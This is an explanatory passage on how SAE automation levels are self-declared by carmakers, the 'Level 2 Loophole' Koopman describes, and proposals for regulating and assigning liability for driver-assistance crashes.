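SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", but lawmakers have adopted them. According to Koopman, many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only to systems designated Level 3, 4 or 5. The rules that apply to a company's cars can therefore depend on what the company says about its own design.

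Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that federal guidance issued in 2016 made manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels under SAE's definitions. NHTSA would review the designations and advise a manufacturer if it disagreed, but classification still began with the manufacturer's knowledge of its own design.

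A robotaxi prototype with a safety driver and an advanced Level 2 car with an owner at the wheel may behave identically, and each has a person who is supposed to step in. Koopman writes that the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". A company that calls its prototype Level 2 can avoid state rules for autonomous vehicles and blame the person in the car for a crash, which Koopman calls the "Level 2 Loophole". The company might even use the Level 2 label when a remote employee supervises ten cars at once.

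SAE's own text does not support that manoeuvre, since it classifies a prototype designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. But a regulator who suspects that a company has misdescribed its intentions can't settle the matter by testing the car, because SAE levels are assigned according to design intent rather than measured.

Koopman proposes regulating cars by what officials can observe. He would apply the rules for autonomous vehicles to any car that a remote operator can move, directly or indirectly, and to any robotaxi without a driver or driving controls inside, whatever level its maker declares. He would also cover the most advanced Level 2 systems, though the boundary is harder to draw there because privately owned cars can now make turns and stop at traffic lights. European regulators instead use a UN regulation that covers Level 2 systems, so a Level 2 label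 does not exempt a car from the rules there.

Foreseeable misuse does not by itself change a car's SAE level, but it can change what the maker has to do and pay. NHTSA pointed to foreseeable misuse when it examined Autopilot, and Tesla recalled two million cars, which remained Level 2 after the recall. A Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for the crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, even though the person at the wheel was legally the driver. California used rules against deception to act against Tesla's marketing and did not have to reclassify the cars.

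Research on drivers matters in such cases because it affects what a maker could have foreseen. Koopman argues that makers should design against reasonably predictable misuse, such as people planning to let the car take them home after a night of drinking. As evidence of a particular kind of misuse accumulates, it becomes harder for the maker to claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

Mukherjee and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that existing doctrines of negligence and product liability offer no settled way to divide responsibility between a human driver and a computer that is steering. Rachum-Twaig and Perl propose a separate legal role of "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the system had supplied adequate alerts and information about the road and its own state.

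Under the proposal, the two alerts that the San Antonio driver received in the 30 seconds before the crash would count against him. It would count in his favour that the owner's manual did not mention that the cruise control would ignore a stationary car at his speed. A court could weigh both facts without deciding whether the car was really Level 2, and without assuming that he had been supervising it because its designated level required him to.
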